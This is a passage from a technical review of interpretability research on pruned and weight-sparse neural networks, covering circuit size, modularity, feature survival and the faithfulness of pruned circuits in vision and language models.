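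These changes are hard to interpret because pruning also damaged the networks. With about 28 percent of the weights left, accuracy on birds had fallen from 84.8 to 48 percent. The concept-based classifier still reached 66 percent, so it must have disagreed with the pruned network on at least 18 percent of the images. Its concepts show what information remained in the activations, but the network may not have used it.

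### Clusters in the wiring

Pruning might also help by dividing the network into parts that an investigator could study one at a time. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, tested for this using only the weights. They treated the neurons as points and the absolute weights as the strengths of the links between them, and used a standard algorithm to divide the points into k groups, X₁ to X_k. They scored the division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

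n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, outside Xᵢ) ÷ vol(Xᵢ)

W is the total strength of the links that leave group i. The volume, vol, is the sum of the strengths of all links at each neuron in the group, so links inside the group count twice. A group with internal links of total strength 4 and outgoing links of total strength 2 has a volume of 10 and contributes 2/10 = 0.2 to the n-cut. A lower n-cut means the groups are better separated.

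Dividing n-cut by k gives the probability that a randomly chosen link leaves its group. The group is chosen at random first, then one of the link ends in that group, with stronger links more likely to be chosen.

Any sparse network may divide into groups fairly well simply because it has few links. To control for this, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which changes their arrangement but keeps the number of zeros and the sizes of the other weights. They made 320 shuffled copies of each network and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than all of them.

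Their networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). A second phase of training pruned 90 percent of the weights. Half the experiments used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. The table converts the average n-cuts for four groups into the chance that a link leaves its group.

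| Images | Dropout | Pruned network | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 50.0% | 51.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 46.0% | 51.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 47.0% | 49.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 43.2% | 50.3% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 51.5% | 50.0% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 46.0% | 49.9% | 9 of 10 |

The effect is often statistically clear but small. In untrained dense networks the chance was between 57 and 62 percent, so most of the improvement also appears in the shuffled copies and comes from sparsity alone. Even in the most clustered networks, more than 40 percent of a typical group's link strength led outside the group. On CIFAR-10 without dropout, five of the ten networks were less clustered than all of their shuffled copies.

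The researchers then trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clustered than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorized the labels, and all ten were more clustered than every shuffle. So clustering beyond what sparsity produces seems to depend on learning, even if what the network learns is meaningless. The memorizing networks had the same average n-cut as those trained on clothing without dropout, even though random labels follow no rule that a reader could discover.

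For some groups, removing the group's neurons from a layer reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons, so those groups matter to performance. This does not show what any group does, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* says it provides "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiments, using 12 groups, 50 shuffles and five networks per condition. Fully connected networks were more clustered than all their shuffles even before pruning. Pruning increased the difference in n-cut between a network and the average of its shuffles from 0.14 to 0.30 on MNIST, and from 0.20 to 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST.

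After pruning, three of the five networks trained with an L2 penalty on each dataset were more clustered than all their shuffles. No L1 network was, before or after pruning. The pruned L1 networks trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. The shuffles' low score probably doesn't reflect useful modules, because an L1 penalty can concentrate the weight in a few connections, and shuffling these may leave small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest, which lowers n-cut. Filan and colleagues found such isolated groups in some L2 networks and retrained them.

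The results also depended on the type of network. After pruning, no small convolutional network was more clustered than all its shuffles, whatever the penalty. On each dataset, all five networks trained with an L2 penalty passed this test before pruning, and none passed afterwards. Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed reliably after pruning only if they had been trained with dropout. Six well-known ImageNet classifiers, not pruned for the study, were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though often by a small margin. Pruning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for clustered wiring. Filan and colleagues also tried penalizing poor clustering directly.

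### Features in pruned language models

Recent studies of language models examine whether the original model's features survive pruning. Most prune once, without retraining, and look for features with a sparse autoencoder. Some use Wanda as well as magnitude pruning. Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its input.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used one fixed autoencoder to extract features from both the original and the pruned model on the same text. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. When the smallest 17.5 percent of weights were removed from Pythia-70M, a very small model, 61 percent of features survived. When the smallest 16 percent were removed from Google's Gemma-2-2B, 39 percent survived. Nearly all the others were blurred, meaning their correlations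 were between 0.5 and 0.9.

Duan also rounded the original weights to six bits, which changes their values slightly but doesn't make the model meaningfully sparse. Rounding and pruning damaged mostly the same features, and the amounts of damage had a rank correlation of 0.98. At this mild level, pruning seems to act much like noise in the weights. If it were simplifying the computation, we would expect its effects to differ more from those of rounding.

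Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate autoencoders on the original and pruned versions of three models with one to two billion parameters. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction closely matched one in the pruned model's autoencoder. When 30 percent of Gemma 2's weights were removed, 79 percent of features survived Wanda pruning and 21 percent survived magnitude pruning. Rare features survived far more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of Gemma 3's weights, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15 percent of the most common fifth.

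Pruning may favour rare features less than these figures suggest. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared only 1 to 4 percent of their features, whereas the autoencoders compared between the original and pruned models had the same random start. Borobia and colleagues argue that survival rates well above 1 to 4 percent reflect real effects of pruning, but the shared start could explain part of the difference. It could also make rare features more likely to match. Training adjusts a feature mainly on inputs that activate it, so a rare feature would stay closer to its starting direction in both autoencoders.

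Surviving pruning did not indicate that a feature was important either. Borobia and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features had nearly the same average effect, differing by at most 1.2 percent.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found milder effects in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and autoencoders trained on the original models still worked on the pruned ones with only slight losses. This need not conflict with Duan's result, because Wanda is gentler than magnitude pruning and an autoencoder can reconstruct the overall activations well even if many individual features have shifted. The finding suggests that tools built for the original model can remain useful after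 pruning, but it is not evidence that the pruned model is simpler.

Pruning can also change what a known circuit does without removing any of its parts. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed whole neurons or attention heads instead of single weights. After they removed 30 percent of the neurons by weight size, all 26 attention heads in the circuit were still present, but the model preferred the right name in 17.7 percent of cases, down from 94.8 percent. One of the heads that normally copy "Mary" directed 60 percent of its attention to "John" and 12 percent to "Mary".

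This model was less damaged, by a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, than one that had lost 30 percent of its heads at random, even though the second model chose the right name twice as often. The cause is less certain, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this mismatch to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, but their stated method removes those with the smallest.

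### Pruning a finished network and training a sparse one

The studies of image networks disagree partly because they measure different things. Network dissection scores a unit by where it responds, not by how many connections produce the response. A dog detector with 168 incoming weights scores the same as one with 1,000 if both highlight the same pixels. The n-cut depends only on the connections, not on what the neurons respond to. Pruning can therefore improve one score while leaving the other unchanged.

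*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) used several kinds of measure on the same vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. Pruning made its weights more modular, but its neurons, autoencoder features and circuits were no simpler than the dense model's. The circuits for recognizing particular classes contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. These circuits had as many nodes as before, and those for different classes overlapped just as much. Retraining a dense copy without pruning changed the measures about as much as pruning did, except for those of weights and circuits. Without this control, researchers could easily attribute the effects of extra training to sparsity.

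The result also depends on whether connections are limited during training or only afterward. A finished dense network may be far from any sparse solution, as the copying network was at 45 degrees. When Gao and colleagues kept most weights at zero throughout training, the circuits for their test tasks were about 16 times smaller than those they could extract from dense models with similar loss.

Frankle and Bau's procedure falls between the two. Retraining from an early point let the network form new features, but only within a set of connections chosen by pruning a dense network. Their limit on the number of weights was also much looser. With 16.8 percent of the weights left, a neuron with 1,000 possible inputs keeps 168 on average, compared with about one in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

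## What happens when most weights are held at zero during training?

During training, Gao and colleagues gradually tightened a limit on how many connections a network could use, so the network had to learn a solution that used few of them. They then measured the size of the smallest circuit the network needed for each of several simple tasks.

### A language model with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers, a context of 256 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels, per token. They learned to predict Python code written by versions of GPT-4, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive programs and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that the simple programs would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they didn't test this.

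After every update by AdamW, a standard optimizer, the procedure enforces an L0 budget, which limits the number of nonzero weights. It keeps the same fraction of weights nonzero in every matrix. The limit also covers biases and token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. The matrices start dense, and the limit tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero.

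Such a tight limit can leave a neuron with no connections, so the procedure tries to keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel. The researchers suspect this rule makes some neurons look less clear than they should, because it keeps neurons that training would otherwise have dropped.

They also limited activations, letting only the quarter with the largest absolute values pass through at several points in each block. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

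The model keeps one dense part, a table with a number for each ordered pair of tokens in the vocabulary (about 4.2 million in total). The table adjusts the prediction based only on the current token. Without it, the model would have to use its few connections to memorize which tokens tend to follow which. The table is still easy to interpret because each entry concerns just one pair of tokens.

### How to measure the size of a circuit

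The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it must choose whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, and the right choice depends on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

A circuit's size is its number of edges. Each point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel counts as a node, so a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

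To find a circuit, the researchers give every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off mean-ablates it. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token, so the result is one circuit for the whole task. They train the switches to minimize:

task loss + c × number of nodes switched on

The constant c sets how much the procedure favours small circuits. Each switch is either off or on, so it has no useful gradient, and the procedure uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss of 0.15, and it corrects the circuit's confidence by scaling and shifting its final output. Gao and colleagues aren't sure this correction is justified in general.

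Finding good pruning settings takes 256 runs for each combination of model and task. The final score is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks. Circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges average to 100 this way, instead of 505 with an arithmetic mean, so one very large circuit has less influence on the score.

### Smaller circuits and less capable models

Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar capability, and this ratio was about the same for stricter and looser target losses. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit was also necessary for that task.

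Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models. Between ten channels and ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges, while a sparse model might have 20. A lower count could therefore mean only that most weights are missing, as *Sparse but Not Simpler* found for a pruned vision transformer.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reports a replication that counted nodes instead of connections. Drori trained sparse and dense models on short stories and pruned them for three tasks. Sparse models needed fewer nodes to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. For choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits therefore seems to hold for nodes as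 well as connections, though not equally for every task. Drori also argues that the pruned circuits can misrepresent what the full model does.

Dense models may also be less tangled than the comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control an ordinary language model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. They used different tasks and a different method of finding circuits, so their count can't be compared with the 16-fold difference.

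Gao and colleagues varied the size of the model, the number of nonzero weights and the amount of training:

| Change | Prediction of ordinary code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | worse | smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | generally larger |

Widening the model helps because it spreads the same number of connections over more neurons. If a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns keeps 1 percent of its weights, each row has about 20 of them. Doubling the rows and columns without adding nonzero weights reduces that to about 10. A wider model also allows more patterns of connection.

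Sparsity improves interpretability when researchers measure it by circuit size, but may reduce it by another measure. In this second test, they allowed each node in a circuit only two activation values. A node that still works under this restriction is easier to explain, because its exact strength doesn't matter. The results were noisy, but circuits generally survived the restriction better in models with more nonzero weights.

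The largest models that stayed interpretable had tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the abstract of their 2026 paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, Gao and colleagues still describe going beyond that size as a challenge.

### Closing a string

The 12-node circuit for closing strings is small enough to follow in full. According to OpenAI, the embeddings put single and double quotes in different residual channels. The two neurons in the first layer use these channels to detect the presence and type of an opening quote, and the later attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

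The head finds the quote because its query is a positive constant. The match between query and key then depends only on the key, which is large at an opening quote and small elsewhere. Suppose that the match is 5 at the quote and 0 at each of two later tokens. The share of attention that goes to the quote is:

e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.99

If the type signal is +1 for a double quote, the end of the string receives about +0.99 for a double quote and about −0.99 for a single quote. The words inside the string hardly affect these values.

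Gao and colleagues checked that the query was close to constant by fixing it at one value, which barely changed the model's loss across all the training text. They also found that, throughout that text, the channel carrying the quote type to the output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. However, they chose this channel as a good example, and other nodes were less consistent.

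The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers think there are few enough connections to follow that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

In a harder task, the model has to end a list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

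1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels.
2. In layer 2, an attention head adds up these channels to detect opening brackets. Its query is close to zero, so it attends to all tokens about equally and outputs the detector's average over the context. This average serves as the model's estimate of nesting depth.
3. In layer 4, another head uses the estimate as its query. The head has an attention sink, a fixed option that absorbs its attention when nothing else matches well. If the estimate is low, the sink wins and the head writes almost nothing. If the estimate is high, the head writes a signal that favours two closing brackets.

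An average is a poor substitute for a count, which made two kinds of failure predictable. The invented numbers below assume that the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the model predicts two closing brackets when the average exceeds 0.15.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two, correct |
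| Nested list with a long inner row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two, wrong |

Both failures occurred. A comment containing unmatched brackets made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets. Long nested lists made it predict only one bracket, even before pruning. The errors followed the decline in the channel that carries the depth estimate.

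This is the paper's best evidence for legibility, because a short description of the circuit was enough to predict correctly how the full model would behave on new kinds of input. Dense models of similar capability also made this error on long lists. They may average over the context too, but any other method that weakens with distance would produce the same error.

The description leaves out much of the circuit. Gao and colleagues reduced it to seven nodes and four edges by removing parts that looked redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested the most important case. Attention layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, apparently to amplify layer 2's signal. Deleting its contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats per token (nats are the usual unit of loss for language models). Replacing it with a rescaled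 copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most of what layer 3 adds to this channel seems redundant.

The circuit for tracking a variable's type is harder to describe completely. When the code assigns a set or a string to a variable called `current`, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type. When `current` appears again, a later head uses that name to find the token and copies the type from it. Circuits like this are hard to trace mainly because their parts have many other connections.

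| Circuit | Parts in the description | Connections to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without data from the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | probably not |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | perhaps not |

The last column gives the researchers' own judgment. They chose these three circuits because they looked simple, so most of the other 17 are probably harder.

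### Mixed nodes and expensive training

Many nodes in the harder circuits still have several meanings. A concept may be spread over a few nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because their models are too narrow to give every concept its own node, since they have thousands of channels while large sparse autoencoders have millions of units. Another possibility they raise is that a small amount of superposition may be so efficient that training will always produce some. Outside these circuits, most of the network remains unexplained, although *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports short, tested descriptions for 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two dense ones.

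The most serious obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same capability, both in training and in use.

Holding most weights at zero doesn't normally make training faster, because AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and normally take as long to multiply a block of mostly zeros as a full one. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the circuits built for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the more flexible circuits that could skip scattered zeros. Skipping zeros therefore saves time only when nearly all the weights are zero.

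Training is even harder to speed up. Choosing which weights to keep at each step requires gradients for all of them, including those currently at zero. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, and the models start out dense. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of sparse network ever to become as efficient as a dense one.

Limiting how many neurons are active seems to require a much smaller increase in model size than limiting how many weights are nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models and estimated that a model with 8 active neurons per layer instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. Their models have dense weights, however, so each neuron still has many connections to trace.

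In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts in return for very clean circuits. Features that share directions in a dense network can acquire accidental connections, called interference weights, that serve no purpose. Weight sparsity is a direct way to prevent them.

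Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable sparse model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. They don't plan to build frontier models this way, but if sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, researchers could use the interpretable model to learn what to look for in larger systems.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

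The sparse model still learns to predict code, but training also encourages it to match the dense model. Each encoder and decoder is trained to convert one model's activations into the other's. The prediction should also stay close to the dense model's own when one model processes the first few blocks and the other finishes. With eight blocks there would be 256 ways to mix the two models, so training covers only those that switch once.

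The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and using the bridges to transfer the change to the dense model. In one test, the input contained a double-quoted string, and they set the channel for quote type to the value it would have for a single-quoted string. The transferred change sharply increased the probability that the dense model would close the string with a single quote.

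In the other test, the input ended in `return True`, which a new line should follow. The researchers changed a channel that normally indicates whether a line begins with a word such as `while` or `if`, and so needs a colon at the end. This made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Both results suggest that the sparse channel corresponds to something the dense model uses. They don't establish that the dense model computes it in the same way, because changing a signal can have the right effect on the output however the model normally produces that signal. The evidence also covers only two channels, which the researchers chose by hand, in four-layer models. A bridge still requires sparse training, though this might take less compute if the sparse model only had to cover a narrow but important behaviour. Gao and colleagues give deception and refusing requests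 as examples.

### Replacing dense weights with sparse factors

A cheaper approach is to look for sparse connections in a dense model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Writing the weight matrix W as a product AB inserts a layer of intermediate units between its inputs and outputs. The nonzero entries in column i of A show which inputs feed unit i, and those in row i of B show which outputs it affects. A unit with three inputs and three outputs has six connections but contributes to nine entries of W. A few such units can therefore produce a W with hardly any zeros.

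The method chooses A and B to minimize the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², where h is a list of activations entering the matrix W, recorded on a small sample of text. A and B together may have no more than a fixed number of nonzero entries. Measuring the error on recorded activations concentrates these limited connections on inputs that the model encounters.

Another version needs no text and makes AB as close as possible to W. When Yan and colleagues allowed only a quarter as many nonzero entries as in W, this version had a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used text. Yet the version that used text preserved the model's predictions better, so similar weights are an imperfect sign of similar behaviour.

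The first test replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 with sparse factors. These came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while methods that train a replacement needed about a million. One such method was the transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate an MLP using few active units. When the replacements were equally accurate, the sparse factors also needed fewer edges to reproduce the model's behaviour on four tasks. A test on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

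Splitting a matrix into units isn't enough to make circuits small. Two exact factorizations with dense factors needed more edges than the sparse factors did on the same GPT-2 matrix. This is partly a result of measuring size by counting edges, since a densely connected unit has hundreds of them or more.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 and compared the result with a model trained sparsely from the start.

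| Model | Nonzero weights in its blocks | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 26.77 million | 4.19 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after further training | 26.77 million | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 26.77 million | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

The further training adjusted only the nonzero entries, so it added no connections. It took less than 1 percent of the text to bring the loss down to that of the sparsely trained model. This figure doesn't include the much larger amount of text that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2, so the saving applies only when a suitable dense model is available.

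The two sparse models needed similar numbers of edges on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the sparsely trained model did little or no damage, so those circuits failed the necessity test. These results may not apply to Gao and colleagues' models, because Yan and colleagues trained their comparison model without any limit on activity.

The factors also keep far more connections than OpenAI's sparsest models do, with 26.77 million nonzero entries, about a third as many as the weights they replace. The factorization isn't unique, so a different sample of text, starting point or limit could produce different units. The researchers examined the meaning of only six units, all in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. There is much less evidence that people can understand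 compact circuits than that such circuits are easy to obtain.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows how large the remaining task can be. The researchers calculated every direct connection between the tokens, positions, features and outputs of a dense one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, and found about 331 million connections. Many were interference weights. For instance, one of the strongest connections from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data.

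Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the model's predictions increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent increased it by 0.1 nats. A connection's size was a poor guide to whether it helped, so magnitude pruning would have removed many useful ones. Even after removing 85 percent, about 50 million connections remain, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, so a description that lists them would still be far too long for anyone to read.

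### Adding sparse attention after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced the number of connections between tokens without changing the number of weights. In an ordinary attention head, each token receives at least a little information from every earlier token. They added a gate to each of these connections that blocks all information when closed. The gate is open with probability σ(q·k), where q is the receiving token's query, k is the other token's key, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

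They then continued to train existing models to open as few gates as possible without exceeding a chosen loss:

minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

Training automatically puts more emphasis on closing gates when the loss is below the threshold τ, and more on accurate prediction when the loss rises above it. The dense model can therefore reorganize its attention gradually, whereas imposing a strict limit on a finished model would immediately damage it.

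The method worked on GPT-2 and on OLMo-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target. The researchers trained GPT-2 on 64-token passages, and fewer than ten connections per head remained in an average passage. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests. The loss in capability was therefore small, and the method didn't require training a new model from scratch.

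To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked the parts of each model by their effect on a task and kept the highest-ranked ones until these accounted for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. For the task of copying a sequence of letters, the circuit had 9 attention heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Across all tasks and both models, circuits in the sparse versions had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

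Tracing how one feature affects another also became easier. Given "The opposite of 'large' is", GPT-2 should predict "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 percent of the influence from features for "large" to this prediction, compared with more than 40 in the original. Computing a full graph of such influences took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates transmit no influence and can be skipped.

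These reductions can't be compared directly with the 16-fold reduction at OpenAI, because Gao and colleagues counted individual weights, which are the same for every input, while Draye and colleagues counted edges in the attention pattern, which changes with the input. Draye and colleagues also measured circuits on individual prompts and, for each model, reported whichever of two ablation methods gave the smaller circuit, although averaging over many versions of each task gave broadly similar results.

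The weights inside the attention heads and MLPs remain dense. A person can see which tokens exchange information, but still has to work out what that information is and what the MLPs do with it. The extra training may also have moved some computation from attention into the MLPs, which counting heads and attention edges would not reveal.

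## Do the parts of a weight-sparse model do what they appear to do?

A small circuit explains the original model only if that model gets its answers the same way the circuit does. Researchers call such a circuit faithful. The pruning method that Gao and colleagues use accepts any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, including one that works only because pruning has removed interference from the rest of the network.

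In February 2026, Drori published evidence that this kind of pruning can produce unfaithful circuits. The circuits in Drori's sparse models looked easy to understand, but some were inaccurate descriptions of the models.

### Pruning can solve a nonsense task

In Drori's pronoun task, a prompt such as "when Rita smiled," should continue with "she". Drori made a nonsense version by keeping the prompts and changing the answers, so that "when" was correct after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. English has no such rule, so the model had no reason to learn it. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the "correct" word from the whole vocabulary more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

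The nonsense task needed a larger circuit, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still very few, and anyone who saw only the circuit and its loss would conclude that the model had learned the nonsense rule. Part of the circuit may be real, because the model does distinguish men's names from women's. In that case, only the route from that signal to "when" and "is" would be an artefact of pruning.

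Choosing which weights to keep can make a network perform well above chance, even when the weights themselves are random and untrained. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) left a network's random starting weights unchanged and chose only which ones to keep. The resulting networks reached 86 percent accuracy on MNIST and 41 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each random weight a trainable score and kept the highest-scoring 30 percent in each layer. Their best image classifier reached 73.3 percent on ImageNet, matching a smaller, fully trained network with about as many weights as theirs kept.

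Randomly weighted networks can contain working masks mostly because there are so many possible masks. If a mask works with probability q and there are S possible masks, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − q)^S. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to keep half of 1,000 weights, so a working mask can exist even if q is extremely small. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a working translation model by applying different masks to one layer of random weights. With word embeddings from a trained model, it reached 98 and 92 percent of a trained transformer's score on two benchmarks.

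These masks keep a large share of the weights. Choosing a circuit of 30 nodes allows much less freedom, but a network with 10,000 nodes would still contain more than 10⁸⁷ sets of 30.

One way to check for this problem is to repeat the search on a random network. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, using a pruning method similar to OpenAI's. They searched for subnetworks in BERT, an early language model from Google, while training a small classifier to read out the answers. They then replaced BERT's weights with random ones and searched again. The scores are out of 100.

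| Task | Trained model | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding which words depend on which | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people and places | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Success on the second task clearly depended mostly on what BERT had learned. But in labeling parts of speech, random layers did nearly as well as trained ones, probably because the embeddings already contain much of the necessary information. A circuit that labels parts of speech well is therefore weak evidence about what the trained layers do. Many of the tasks used to study sparse models are at least as simple, so comparing trained layers with random ones would be useful there too.

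### Nodes that change meaning

Drori also compared individual parts before and after pruning. In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for the pronoun task keeps this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The head still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

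The model looks up the name, but a reader of the circuit would conclude that it averages over the whole prompt. On long prompts, averaging should dilute the signal from the name, much as it diluted the depth signal in OpenAI's bracket circuit, while a lookup should be less affected.

Other nodes had different meanings in the pruned and original models:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
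|---|---|---|
| A node in the first layer | negative on women's names | positive on men's names |
| An output of the second layer's attention block | indicates the gender of the first name and favours the matching pronoun | doesn't depend on the first name at the final token |
| An output of the second layer's MLP | negative on questions, near zero on other sentences | doesn't indicate whether a sentence is a question |

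A node can change in this way because pruning removes some of its inputs. Suppose a node computes n − f, where n is 1 for any name and f is 1 for a woman's name. It outputs 1 for men's names and 0 for everything else. If pruning sets n to zero, the node computes −f, which is −1 for women's names and 0 for everything else. Both versions distinguish men's names from women's, so the circuit can still solve the task, but a description of the node based on the pruned model would be wrong for the original.

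### Two rules that agree on the training prompts

A more direct test is whether a circuit makes the same predictions as the model on new kinds of input. Drori used prompts that name two people and require a pronoun for the first, and pruned only on prompts in which the two had different genders. At least two rules work on those prompts:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
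|---|---|---|
| "when Rita fell, Leo helped" | her | her |
| "when Rita fell, Mia helped" | her | him |

Counting only "him" and "her", the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

Drori then pruned this model 100 times, varying the random starting mask and the order of the prompts. In 77 of the runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15, which is the test for accepting a circuit. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as they would if they used only the second name. Others behaved more like the model. The circuits' loss on the pruning prompts did not indicate how differently they would behave on other prompts.

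The model may contain some signal for both rules, with the first usually stronger. Pruning can succeed by keeping the signal for only one rule, and nothing in the procedure favors the rule the model relies on. Including same-gender prompts would prevent this failure, but researchers must already have thought of the alternative rule to include them.

### How normalization amplifies a weak signal

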